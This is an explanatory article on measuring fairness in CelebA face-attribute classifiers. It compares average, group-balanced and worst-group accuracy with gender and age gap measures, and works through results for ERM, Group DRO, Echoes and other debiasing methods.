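# Measuring fairness in image classifiers on CelebA: average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, and gender and age gaps

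## CelebA, its attributes and its subgroups

CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes) is a public dataset of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph has forty yes/no labels for properties such as smiling, wearing a hat or having blond hair, and researchers train image classifiers to predict these labels. Two of the labels concern gender and age, so researchers also use the dataset to study fairness, such as whether a classifier detects smiles as reliably in men as in women, and in old faces as in young ones. Much of this research concerns debiasing methods, which are changes to the data, the training or the decision rule meant to make a classifier rely less on gender or age. To compare these methods, researchers first divide the images into subgroups.

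### The dataset

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built CelebA from images in CelebFaces, an existing face dataset, and had a professional labelling company annotate them. The paper gives rounded figures of ten thousand people with twenty images each, while the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists exactly 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image is labelled with the forty attributes and the positions of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.

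Liu and colleagues created CelebA to develop a neural network that could find a face in a photograph and describe it, not to measure fairness. Their network predicted the forty attributes with an average accuracy of 87%, including 98% on "Male", 92% on "Smiling" and 87% on "Young". Detecting a smile was already fairly easy in 2014, at least when accuracy was measured over all test images.

The official release divides CelebA into 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings such as the length of training) and 19,962 for testing. Each celebrity appears in only one part, so a network cannot score well on the test images by recognising someone from training. The training part contains roughly eight thousand celebrities, and the other two contain about a thousand each. Researchers still use this split. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), for instance, followed it when they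 trained image generators on CelebA for *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*.

CelebA has no "Female" or "Old" label. Papers on fairness read "Male" as gender and "Young" as age, so they count a face not labeled "Male" as female and one not labeled "Young" as old. As *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) stresses, both labels record how a face looked to an annotator, not self-identified gender or verified age. Likewise, a face without the "Smiling" label is just one that the annotator did not mark as smiling.

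### Target attributes, bias attributes and groups

The target attribute is what the classifier must predict, here smiling. A bias attribute, which many papers call a spurious attribute, correlates with the target in the training data but does not define it. Here the bias attribute is gender or age.

When a classifier predicts smiling, gender is a bias attribute only if the proportion of smiling faces in the training set differs between men and women. If both smile equally often, knowing a person's gender does not help to guess whether that person smiles, even if the set contains many more women than men. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) describes a CelebA subset of 39,920 images in which exactly half of the faces smile. The shares of male and female images differ by 22.8 percentage points, and those of young and old by 51.4. The uneven numbers of men and women alone do not make gender a bias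 attribute in this subset.

Some attributes correlate strongly with gender in CelebA as released. Park and He measured a correlation of −0.789 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male". Hair colour is the usual example in research on debiasing. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports only 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images, less than 1%.

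In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) made smiling correlate strongly with gender and age by selecting 8,000 training images from CelebA with a skew ratio of 95% for both. The skew ratio is the share of training images in a class that follow the correlation. About 95% of the smiling faces are female and about 95% are young, while the non-smiling faces are mostly male and mostly old. The 1,000 test images don't have this skew. Hu and colleagues built similar sets for two other targets, narrow eyes and arched eyebrows. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) reused the smiling set-up to test a newer method.

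A group consists of all images that share the same target value and the same value of each bias attribute. The target, gender and age each have two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, and the test set of Hu and colleagues has 125 images of each. An image is bias-aligned on gender if its gender is the one that usually goes with its class in the training data, and bias-conflicting otherwise. The same holds for age. The table shows whether each group is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting on each attribute.

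| Group | On gender | On age | Alignment cell | Training images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling young women | aligned | aligned | AA | 3,610 |
| Smiling old women | aligned | conflicting | AC | 190 |
| Smiling young men | conflicting | aligned | CA | 190 |
| Smiling old men | conflicting | conflicting | CC | 10 |
| Non-smiling old men | aligned | aligned | AA | 3,610 |
| Non-smiling young men | aligned | conflicting | AC | 190 |
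| Non-smiling old women | conflicting | aligned | CA | 190 |
| Non-smiling young women | conflicting | conflicting | CC | 10 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated by assuming 4,000 images in each class and no link between gender and age within a class. This gives 3,610 smiling young women (0.95 × 0.95 × 4,000) but about ten smiling old men for a network to learn from. The real group sizes may differ somewhat, because the two skew ratios alone do not determine them.

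An alignment cell pools the two groups that have the same pattern of alignment, one from each class. The first letter stands for gender and the second for age:

- AA (aligned on both) contains smiling young women and non-smiling old men.
- AC (aligned on gender, conflicting on age) contains smiling old women and non-smiling young men.
- CA (conflicting on gender, aligned on age) contains smiling young men and non-smiling old women.
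- CC (conflicting on both) contains smiling old men and non-smiling young women.

In the balanced test set, each cell has 250 images. For the training set, the same calculation gives about 7,220 images for AA, 380 each for AC and CA, and 20 for CC.

The cells group images by whether a person's gender and age match the pattern in the training data, and each cell of the balanced test set contains as many women as men and as many young faces as old. Hu and colleagues illustrate the cells with "young female", "old female", "young male" and "old male", but those names fit only the smiling images. Among the non-smiling images, old men are the aligned group and young women the doubly conflicting one. A lower accuracy in CA than in AA therefore means that the classifier does worse on people whose gender breaks the pattern in the training data, not that it does worse on men.

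Kappiyath and colleagues also order the cells by how many misleading cues an image contains. AA comes first, then images aligned only on the stronger bias attribute, then images aligned only on the weaker one, and finally CC.

### Why a classifier takes the shortcut

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which papers also call the vanilla baseline. The network's parameters, θ, are adjusted to make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

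J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The formula weights every image equally, regardless of group, so a group of ten images has almost no influence on the average.

In the running example, the rule "women smile, men do not" correctly labels 95% of the 8,000 training images without using the mouth, and fails on about 400. A network that learns this rule early removes most of its loss, and the rest comes from those few images. This is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. Most work on debiasing assumes that networks learn such features before the intended ones because they are easier. This is plausible for gender and smiling, since hair, make-up and face shape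 take up more of the picture than the corners of the mouth.

*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument for a single bias attribute. Let y be +1 for smiling and −1 for not smiling, let s be +1 for one gender and −1 for the other, and let β be the share of training images in which s equals y. The classifier receives one set of noisy features that depend on y and another that depend on s. The paper proves that if β is above one half, regularised logistic regression (a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights) always gives some weight to the gender features. Because the smile features are noisy, gender adds information about the label, and using it lowers the average loss. The theorem assumes a linear classifier and idealised features, so it explains the direction of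 the effect in a deep network but not its size.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, when most of the smiling faces in the training images were female, a classifier was right on 95.4% of smiling women and 70.1% of smiling men. This difference alone could also mean that men's smiles are harder to detect. But if the classifier uses gender as a shortcut for smiling, it should be less accurate on women than on men among non-smiling faces, and the paper does name non-smiling women as a group at risk of low accuracy.

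The effect is similar with two bias attributes. Hu and colleagues trained an ERM network that classified 98.3% of the AA test images correctly, but only 68.5% of the images in the other three cells. When they used a tenth of the training images, accuracy on AA fell only to about 94%, which they take as a sign that networks need little data to learn biased features. This evidence is indirect, because a network can classify an AA image correctly by using the smile instead of gender or age.

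The shortcut does not always show up in the training results. Hu and colleagues found that the training error in each cell dropped close to zero, even for conflicting images. There are so few of these images that a large network can memorise each one, but this does not help it classify new faces. Sagawa and colleagues observed the same with hair colour. Their ERM network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group but still did poorly on blond men in the test set.

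### Methods with and without group labels

Supervised debiasing methods require bias attribute labels for every training image, in this case gender and age. The standard example is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss over all images with the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, so ten images of smiling old men can affect training as much as thousands of images of smiling young women.

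Unsupervised methods do without those labels in training and infer the bias from the behaviour of a model, in most cases from its errors. If a model relies on gender, the images it gets wrong should mostly be smiling men and non-smiling women, and extra weight on these images should push a second model towards the smile itself. The methods that recur in comparisons on CelebA carry this out in different ways:

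- LfF, from *Learning from Failure* (2020), trains one network to be deliberately biased and, at the same time, a second network that concentrates on the images the first one struggles with.
- JTT, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trains an ERM model for a short time, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a final model in which those images count several times.
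- DebiAN alternates between a "discoverer" network, which searches for a division of the images that the classifier treats unequally, and the classifier, which learns to remove that inequality.
- BPA sorts the training images into clusters by the features of a first model and uses the clusters in place of the missing group labels when it reweights the images.
- Echoes repeatedly lowers the weight of images that its biased model misclassifies, and trains the target model with the inverse of those weights.

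Echoes addresses the memorisation described above. Once a biased model has memorised the conflicting images, it classifies them correctly, so its errors no longer reveal the bias. Hu and colleagues therefore halve the weight of a misclassified image after a pass through the data, provided that the error rate of its class is already below a threshold. Such images have less and less effect on the biased model's training, so they remain recognisable as exceptions. JTT addresses the same problem by stopping the first model's training early. Hu and colleagues object that a model at that stage also misclassifies aligned images, which are so numerous that even a small error rate among them adds many wrong candidates.

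The newer comparison by Kappiyath and colleagues includes two further methods. Their own method, Sebra, ranks the images of each class by how early a network learns them and uses the ranking to choose pairs of images for training. DFR keeps the features of an ERM model and retrains only its last layer on unbiased data.

"Unsupervised" here means only that a method doesn't use group labels for the training images. Liu and colleagues still use group labels on a small validation set to choose JTT's settings, and reporting accuracy by group requires group labels for the test images. According to Hu and colleagues, the original evaluations of LfF and JTT covered datasets with a single bias attribute, while those of DebiAN and BPA included datasets with several at once.

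## Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Once every test image has a group label, researchers can compute a separate accuracy for each group. Papers usually summarize these four or eight accuracies in one or two numbers. The same classifier can score close to 100% or below 50%, depending on the summary used.

### The formulas

Let Acc_g be the share of test images in group g that the classifier labels correctly, n_g the number of test images in that group, n the size of the whole test set and G the number of groups. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, define three measures that amount to the following:

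- Average accuracy = Σ (n_g / n) × Acc_g
- Group-balanced accuracy = (1/G) × Σ Acc_g
- Worst-group accuracy = min Acc_g, the lowest accuracy among the groups

Average accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test images. The weighted sum gives the same result, because group g contributes n_g × Acc_g correct answers. A small group has little effect on average accuracy. If accuracy falls by d points in group g alone, average accuracy falls by (n_g / n) × d points. For a group that makes up 1% of the test set, a fall from 100% to zero lowers average accuracy by one point.

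Group-balanced accuracy gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021), which introduced BPA, calls it unbiased accuracy.

Some papers use "average accuracy" for a fourth quantity, in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data instead of the test data. Sagawa and colleagues used it for Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds had the matching background, but in the test set each kind of bird had equal numbers of both backgrounds, so a plain test average would not have measured performance on data like the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses the training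 weights for all its datasets, including CelebA.

On the balanced smiling test set of Hu and colleagues, average and group-balanced accuracy are equal, and complete failure in one of the eight groups lowers both by 12.5 points. Their ERM network is 98.3% accurate on AA and 68.5% accurate elsewhere, which averages to about 76%. If the groups were weighted by their training shares, AA would count for about 90% of the total and the same network would score roughly 95%.

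### Blond hair and gender

The standard example in this literature uses the official CelebA split. The target attribute is blond hair, the bias attribute is gender, and the two together define four groups. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 | 48.9% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 | 37.7% |
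| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 | 12.4% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 | 0.9% |

Each group makes up a similar share of the training and test sets, so average accuracy on this test set is close to in-distribution accuracy. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) makes the same point.

Gender helps predict hair color in only one direction here. About 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, so a classifier can reliably guess that a man is not blond, but guessing that a woman is blond would be wrong for three women in four. A classifier that relies on gender should therefore fail mainly on blond men. In the smiling set-up of Hu and colleagues, the shortcut works in both directions and puts groups in both classes at risk of misclassification.

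The counts are enough to work out how some simple classifiers would score:

| Classifier | Average | Group-balanced | Worst-group | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels nobody blond | 86.7% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always right on women, labels every man non-blond | 99.1% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels everybody blond | 13.3% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin (expected score) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

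The second classifier misclassifies all 180 blond men and loses only 0.9 points of average accuracy. Someone who saw only the 99.1% average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Trained networks show a milder version of this pattern. An ordinary classifier trained by Seo and colleagues reached 95.7% average accuracy, 80.4% group-balanced accuracy and 41.0% worst-group accuracy, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The group-balanced and worst-group figures imply a mean accuracy of about 93.6% for the other three groups.

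The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears on targets other than blond hair. The same paper tested 22 CelebA targets with gender as the bias attribute. Across these targets, the ordinary classifier averaged 72.7% group-balanced accuracy and 39.9% worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.1% for wearing a hat to 2.7% for wearing a necklace.

Methods with similar group-balanced accuracy can also differ widely in worst-group accuracy. For heavy make-up, BPA had a group-balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Group DRO 72.7%, but their worst-group accuracies were 39.8% and 21.4%.

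### The original Group DRO experiment

Sagawa and colleagues turned blond-hair prediction into a benchmark in 2019. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network, on CelebA, once with ERM and once with Group DRO.

Their version of Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm draws an image from one group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the image. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and scales the network's update by the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence over training.

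The experiment compared three training regimes. The standard one ran for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with the usual small penalty on large network weights, known as an ℓ2 penalty. Another made this penalty a thousand times stronger. The last stopped training after a single epoch. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Regime | Method | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
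|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 99.9 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 40.4 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 93.4 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | ERM | 14.2 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| One epoch | Group DRO | 85.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

In the standard regime, Group DRO did not improve on ERM. Once a network has memorised its training images, the loss on every group is close to zero, and so are the average loss, which ERM minimises, and the maximum group loss, which Group DRO minimises. A network that is nearly optimal for ERM is therefore also nearly optimal for Group DRO.

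Strong regularisation (here a large penalty or early stopping) prevents the network from fitting every training image, so ERM and group DRO distribute errors differently across groups. ERM misclassifies many blond men because they barely affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this because it minimises the largest group loss, which would then be the loss on blond men. Regularisation also keeps training and test accuracy closer together, so good results on blond men in the training set carry over to new images.

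Under ERM, both forms of regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy compared with the standard regime. A researcher choosing by average accuracy would have picked the network with the highest average in the table, 95.8%, which classified fewer than four in ten blond men correctly.

In a final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times and chose the networks with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. ERM reached 94.9% average accuracy and 47.8% worst-group accuracy, while Group DRO reached 92.9% and 88.9%. Upweighting, a simpler method that draws training images from each group equally often, reached 92.9% and 83.3%.

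Upweighting makes the groups count equally in training, as group-balanced accuracy does in evaluation. It closed most of the gap to Group DRO in worst-group accuracy. The remaining difference of 5.6 points could partly be chance, since the standard deviations of the two worst-group accuracies were 2.8 and 2.3 points.

### Recent results on the same task

Later results show a similar contrast between ERM and Group DRO. Mahajan and colleagues report 95.7% average, 84.0% group-balanced and 52.0% worst-group accuracy for ERM, against 92.0%, 93.0% and 91.0% for Group DRO. Jo and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 47.7% for ERM, 89.3% for Group DRO and 90.4% for their own extension of Group DRO. PDE, the best method in their comparison, reached 91.0% by training on a group-balanced set and enlarging it in stages. Worst-group accuracy on this benchmark has thus risen only about two points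 since 2019, when it was 88.9%.

Results still depend heavily on how the network is trained. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, kept the features of an ERM-trained ResNet-50 fixed and fitted only the last layer. On the worst group, ERM scored 41.6% (published figure 47.2%), DFR 85.1% (88.3%) and a last-layer version of Group DRO 75.7% (88.9%). They warn that the comparison with the published figures is not like for like, because their training set-up was deliberately simple and their evaluation set was different. ERM comes last in both sets of figures, but Group DRO, whose two scores differ by 13 points, is well behind DFR in the new set and slightly ahead of it in the published one.

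### When the group is fixed in advance

Some papers report accuracy on one group chosen before testing. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls blond men the minority group and reports a "minority group accuracy" of 45% for ERM and 80% for Group DRO with complete group labels. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, lists a related measure, bias-conflicting accuracy, which is the accuracy on a set of groups specified in advance, typically the minority groups of the training set.

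For an ordinary blond-hair classifier, minority-group and worst-group accuracy are usually equal, because the minority group, blond men, is also the worst group. Minority-group accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, which is the minimum over all groups, but it can be much higher. For example, a classifier that labels everybody blond has 100% accuracy on blond men and 0% worst-group accuracy, because it misclassifies everyone who isn't blond.

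Debiasing makes minority-group accuracy and worst-group accuracy more likely to diverge, because it shifts training towards the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on Waterbirds when they added a term to Group DRO that gives smaller groups extra priority. At a moderate setting the group accuracies were balanced, while at a stronger one accuracy rose for the small groups and fell for the large ones. Such overcorrection raises minority-group accuracy, but it lowers worst-group accuracy once a large group becomes the worst.

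Mahajan and colleagues report an average accuracy for Group DRO that is slightly below its group-balanced accuracy. This happens when larger groups tend to have lower accuracy than smaller ones. Readers can't tell from the average, group-balanced and worst-group accuracies whether blond men are still the worst group, so a paper that reports worst-group accuracy should also name that group.

The names of the averages can be misleading. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* also reports an "average group accuracy" above 90% for all methods, including ERM. This figure must give more weight to the large groups. If blond men are at 45%, the plain mean of the four groups is at most (45 + 3 × 100) / 4, or about 86%, even with perfect accuracy on the other three.

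### Two groups or four

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues combine the target with gender, which gives four groups. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) uses the same blond-hair task and cites their work as a precedent, but it groups images by gender alone. It reports a fairness gap rather than the lowest group accuracy, and the lowest accuracy across its two groups would be very different from the usual four-group figure.

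The earlier classifier, which is always right on women and labels every man non-blond, has an accuracy of 100% on women and 97.7% on men, since 7,535 of the 7,715 men in the test set are not blond. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 97.7% if the groups are the two genders, but zero if they are the four combinations of target and gender, because it misclassifies every blond man. Either figure could correctly appear in a table as "worst-group accuracy". Like average accuracy, accuracy on all men hides this failure because blond men are a small share of the total, in this case 2.3% of the men.

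Splitting groups more finely can lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A group's accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part does no better than the whole. In the smiling benchmark, the lowest accuracy among the eight groups is therefore no higher than the lowest among the four alignment cells, each of which pools two groups. Worst-group accuracies are comparable between papers only if the papers use the same groups.

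### The case for the minimum

The main argument for worst-group accuracy is that it gives a guarantee. Suppose a classifier meets a new population in which group g has the share q_g. Its accuracy there is Σ q_g × Acc_g. Replacing every Acc_g by the lowest one can only reduce this sum, and the shares add up to one, so:

Σ q_g × Acc_g ≥ min Acc_g

Average accuracy equals worst-group accuracy when the whole population belongs to the worst group, so no higher guarantee can hold for every mix of groups. The hardest mix for a model puts all its weight on a single group. Sagawa and colleagues derive Group DRO from this fact, stated for losses, and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) still relies on it.

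Average accuracy ranks the tuned ERM and Group DRO networks of 2019 correctly only for populations that resemble the test set. On CelebA's own mix of groups, ERM is ahead by 94.9% to 92.9%. If half of the images showed blond men, ERM could score at most 73.9%, even if it classified every other image correctly, while Group DRO would score at least 88.9%, its worst-group accuracy.

The guarantee assumes that the groups change in size but not in content. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption by including only blond men without glasses among the blond men in the training set, then testing on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the usual split to 59.8%, while its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. The bound did not hold for blond men who looked different from those on whom it was measured. Their method, which also prepares the network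 for changes within each group, reached 72.1%, which reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

A critic might add that the guarantee covers absurd cases, such as a population made up entirely of blond men. The formulation of Jo and colleagues could address this by limiting how far the group shares may move from those in training. The worst-case accuracy is in-distribution accuracy if the shares cannot move at all, and worst-group accuracy if they can move without limit. A user who knows roughly what population to expect could choose a limit in between. Jo and colleagues set no limit because work on spurious correlations usually assumes no reliable knowledge of the future group shares.

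### The case against it

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the group with the lowest accuracy. If one classifier has accuracies of 99%, 98%, 95% and 80% on the four groups, in the order of the table of counts, and another has 80% on every group, both have a worst-group accuracy of 80%. On the CelebA test set, their average accuracies would be about 98% and 80%.

Most papers report average accuracy next to the minimum, which is enough for this example but not for all others. With eight groups, readers can learn little from these two numbers about a small group whose accuracy is not quite the lowest. Listing every group's accuracy would solve this but require a wider table.

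The objection is stronger when researchers use worst-group accuracy to choose between models, since a choice needs a single number. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) argues that choosing by the worst validation group ignores information from the other groups and assumes that this group resembles the worst group in the test data. The paper proposes a softer rule that counts the errors of several poorly performing groups.

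Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, suggest a similar remedy, which is to measure accuracy on the M worst groups instead of only the worst one. They tested it on collections of images that they had restyled to create up to 400 groups each. When there were many groups, choosing settings by this measure led to better final worst-group accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself.

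The other main objection is that the result depends on how researchers define the groups. On the blond-hair task, Mahajan and colleagues divided the images by eyeglasses, hats and earrings as well as by hair colour and gender, which gave 32 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy was 52.0% for ERM and 91.0% for Group DRO with four groups, but 0.0% for both with 32.

ERM does not use group labels in training, so its drop comes almost entirely from the new way of measuring. Group DRO trained with the 32 groups, so its result reflects both a different network and a different measurement. Four other methods had standard errors of about 15 to 26 points over three runs. Variation this large would be expected if the minimum depended on a group with only a handful of test images. A measured minimum also tends to be lower than the true one, especially when groups are small.

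Even with few groups, the worst group can change when the test data change. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested this for language models on CivilComments, a collection of online comments grouped by the identities they mention, by redrawing the test data at random. The group that was originally worst remained so in fewer than half of the draws. Of the distinguishable differences in worst-group accuracy found on one half of the data, 60% held on the other half, compared with 89% for a mean over the groups. These percentages come from text data and do not carry over to CelebA, but worst-group accuracy is also a minimum over groups there.

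Defenders of worst-group accuracy can reply that researchers should use prior knowledge to choose the groups. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by a correlation they already suspect, instead of splitting the data in every possible way. An accuracy of zero on blond men with hats, glasses and earrings may reflect the size of that group more than the quality of the classifier.

The groups used in training don't have to match the test groups exactly. In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO without the gender label, using "Wearing Lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO therefore kept most of its benefit despite the poor choice of training groups. The three figures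 are comparable only because all three networks were tested on the same four groups.

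## Gender gap and age gap on a balanced test set

Worst-group accuracy shows how badly a classifier does on its weakest group, but not whether gender or age is the reason. If the weakest group is smiling old men, the low score could come from their gender, their age or the combination of the two. Hu and colleagues therefore also report a gender gap and an age gap for their smiling experiment. Each gap is the difference between accuracy on images that follow the correlation in the training data and accuracy on images that break it.

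### The Echoes protocol

Hu and colleagues used their 8,000 skewed training images and 1,000 balanced test images to compare Echoes, their own method, with five other debiasing methods and ERM. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, for 100 epochs with each method and averaged the results of three runs.

The reported accuracy is from the last epoch, even if an earlier epoch was better. Picking the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy would require validation images with gender and age labels, and the assumption is that nobody knows the biases in advance.

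Equal group sizes matter for the gaps because, if the test set had the same skew as the training set, only two or three of its 1,000 images would break the pattern on both gender and age. The balanced set has 250. Its four alignment cells also match in their numbers of smiling faces, women and young people, so they differ only in how these properties are combined.

### From cell accuracies to gaps

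With the first letter of each cell standing for gender and the second for age, the gender gap is:

gender gap = (|Acc_AA − Acc_CA| + |Acc_AC − Acc_CC|) / 2

The first term compares AA and CA. Age follows the training pattern in both cells, but gender follows it only in AA. The second term makes the same comparison between AC and CC, where age breaks the pattern. Because each term holds age alignment fixed, the difference can be attributed to gender. The gender gap is the mean of the two terms.

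The age gap follows by swapping the roles of the two attributes, so that each term keeps the alignment on gender fixed:

age gap = (|Acc_AA − Acc_AC| + |Acc_CA − Acc_CC|) / 2

A network that predicted a smile for every woman and no man would be right on all of AA and AC and wrong on all of CA and CC, so its gender gap would be 100 points and its age gap zero. A network that predicted a smile for every young person and no old person would have a gender gap of zero and an age gap of 100 points.

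The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so differences in opposite directions do not cancel. If a network is ten points better on AA than on CA but ten points worse on AC than on CC, its gender gap is ten points, whereas averaging the signed differences would give zero.

ERM provides a worked example. Hu and colleagues report that its error rate rises when an image breaks one pattern and is highest when it breaks both. Given that order, the published averages are enough to calculate the accuracy in each cell:

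| Cell | Gender | Age | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | aligned | aligned | 98.3% |
| AC | aligned | conflicting | 94.7% |
| CA | conflicting | aligned | 64.8% |
| CC | conflicting | conflicting | 46.2% |

The gender gap is (33.5 + 48.5) / 2 = 41.0 points, and the age gap is (3.6 + 18.6) / 2 = 11.1 points. As a check, the three conflicting cells average 68.6%, close to the 68.5% that Hu and colleagues report separately.

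The age gap of 11.1 is thus the mean of two very different numbers. Breaking the age pattern lowers ERM's accuracy by less than four points when gender still predicts the right label, but by almost nineteen when gender is misleading too. A plausible explanation is that the network relies mainly on gender, and that age changes the prediction only in cases that are already doubtful.

The cells also combine groups. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 36.0%, ten points below its accuracy on CC. If the worst group is one of the two groups in CC, the other group's accuracy must be about 56%.

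### The results for smiling

The table gives the results from 2023, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 11.1 |
| Group DRO | 76.2 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 11.3 |
| LfF | 75.0 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 9.8 |
| JTT | 77.8 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 11.1 |
| DebiAN | 74.5 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 |
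| BPA | 76.3 | 37.1 | 37.6 | 12.1 |
| Echoes | 69.5 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Only Echoes did much better than ERM. The gender gaps of the other five debiasing methods lie between 37.6 and 42.1 points, and three training runs are hardly enough to separate results this close. Even Group DRO, the only method that used gender and age labels in training, narrowed the gender gap by just 0.4 points. It failed similarly on blond hair when nothing kept the network from memorising the training images.

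Echoes narrowed the gender gap by 33.7 points and the age gap by 4.3, and raised worst-group accuracy by 22.7 points. Its average group accuracy was the lowest in the table, 6.5 points below ERM's. Hu and colleagues interpret the low average and high worst-group accuracy as a sign that the groups' accuracies are close together. Echoes also had by far the smallest gender gap on their other two targets, narrow eyes and arched eyebrows.

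For all methods except Echoes, the gender gap is at least three times the age gap, although both attributes have the same skew ratio. How much a classifier relies on a shortcut therefore depends on more than the strength of the correlation. Gender may be easier to see in a photograph, and the original CelebA network of 2014 predicted gender more accurately than age.

Newer methods have reached higher worst-group accuracies on this task. Kappiyath and colleagues report 65.3% for Sebra. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports 63.4% for a method that edits training photographs to create more images that break the pattern. The comparison is rough because ERM reached 46.9% in the *BiasEdit* experiment instead of 36.0%. Neither paper uses the gap formula given above. Kappiyath and colleagues measure drops from in-distribution accuracy, and *BiasEdit* reports no gaps for this task.

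### A classifier that always answers "smiling"

Suppose a classifier ignores the photograph and always answers "smiling". In AA, it is right about the 125 smiling young women and wrong about the 125 non-smiling old men, so its accuracy is 50%. The other three cells also contain 125 smiling and 125 non-smiling faces, so its accuracy is 50% there too. Both gaps are then exactly zero:

gender gap = age gap = (|50 − 50| + |50 − 50|) / 2 = 0

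The classifier has smaller gender and age gaps than every method in the table above, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every face that isn't smiling.

The failure doesn't show up in the gaps because each cell pools two groups from different classes. The classifier has 100% accuracy on four groups and 0% on the other four, and every cell contains one of each. The zero gaps are correct, since the classifier does treat women and men, and young and old people, alike, but they don't measure whether it can detect a smile.

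A trained network can come close to this case. In *Learning to Ignore*, Boedi and Grabner (2021) trained a network to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label from features that should not reveal gender. When they gave the fairness term enough weight, the skew between women and men no longer affected their fairness measures, but accuracy fell to about 55%. The network had become poor at recognising faces without the label, for both women and men. They warn that trivial models can have very small gaps.

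### What pooling the classes is good for

Pooling does help distinguish a gender shortcut from a general difficulty with men's faces. If a classifier is 20 points less accurate on men than on women, whether or not they smile, the men who make up half of each cell lower its accuracy by ten points, and the gender gap remains zero.

A shortcut from gender to smiling, by contrast, widens the gap. Hu and colleagues accordingly list the gaps under the heading "Bias reliance".

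The drawback is that the gender gap can't show whether a classifier works equally well for women and men. A classifier that was right about every woman and wrong about every man would have an accuracy of 50% in each cell, and so a gender gap of zero. Readers could easily misunderstand the name, because it suggests a comparison between women and men.

### Which side is worse off

The absolute values in the formula remove the direction of each difference. Echoes has a gender gap of 7.3 points, which could mean that its network still does worse on images whose gender breaks the training pattern, or that the method has overcorrected and the network now does worse on images that follow the pattern. The two differences in the formula could also have opposite directions. *B-Fair* (2026), a paper on fairness between individuals in different places, notes that its own measure has the same limit, because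 an absolute difference does not show who is at a disadvantage.

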